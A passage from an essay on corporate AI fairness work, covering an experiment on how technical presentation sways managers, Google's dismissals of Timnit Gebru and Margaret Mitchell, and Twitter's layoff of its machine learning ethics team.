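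The second study suggests that presentation can matter too. Participants read a report for or against the AI system. One version repeated the argument in mathematical notation and came from a physicist, while the other had the same wording without the notation and came from a sociologist. The mathematical version made a favourable report 0.27 standard deviations more persuasive and an unfavourable one 0.21 standard deviations more damaging. The experiment changed the notation, the typesetting and the expert's field together, so it can't separate their effects. Smith's experts usually chose simple measures so that executives would understand them, but these participants gave the argument more weight when it looked technical, even though the mathematics added nothing to it.

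As in the regulation experiment, the answers had no consequences for participants' companies or careers. Only 40% to 49% of participants said they made, or might make, such decisions at work. Together, the experiments show that messages can change what managers intend to do, but they do not show that any company later tested more groups or repaired more systems.

### Dismissals at Google and cuts at Twitter

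The clearest sign that a company has withdrawn its support for fairness work is that the people who do it leave. In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the face analysis audit and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including biased output and high energy use. Google already used such models in its search engine. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

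Gebru set conditions for staying, which included learning who had reviewed the paper and how. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it overlooked research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. Google also objected to an email in which she criticised the company's diversity efforts.

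In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

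Google had specific reasons for each decision, and the public record doesn't settle how much the critical research contributed. It did not close the team. In February 2021 it put Marian Croak in charge of responsible AI, and a few months later she said the company planned to double its AI ethics staff to 200. But a company can pay for more fairness research and still decide which conclusions its employees may publish. A count of jobs would have shown progress at Google in 2021, even though Gebru's former colleagues would have told an interviewer that criticism was dangerous.

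Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. A week later, the company dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, including nearly all of the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, led by Rumman Chowdhury. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

The losses explain why Twitter cut staff, but not why it cut almost all of this team. Yoel Roth, then its head of safety, said the same layoffs removed only about 15% of the trust and safety staff, who dealt with abuse on the platform. That contrast suggests the new management considered daily moderation necessary and research on the company's algorithms optional. It doesn't show hostility to fairness in particular, since a company that needs to save money quickly often closes whole teams.

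These cases became famous because the people and companies were prominent, so they don't show how often such dismissals happen. They do show how much a company's fairness work can depend on a few jobs. Facebook's researchers had at least stayed to argue for their hate speech plan, though executives rejected most of it. In 2021, Chowdhury's team had tested Twitter's automatic photo cropping and reported that it favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter changed how it displayed photographs. The team had also invited outsiders to look for further biases and paid for the best findings. Twitter had done all of this voluntarily and had no obligation to continue after the layoffs.
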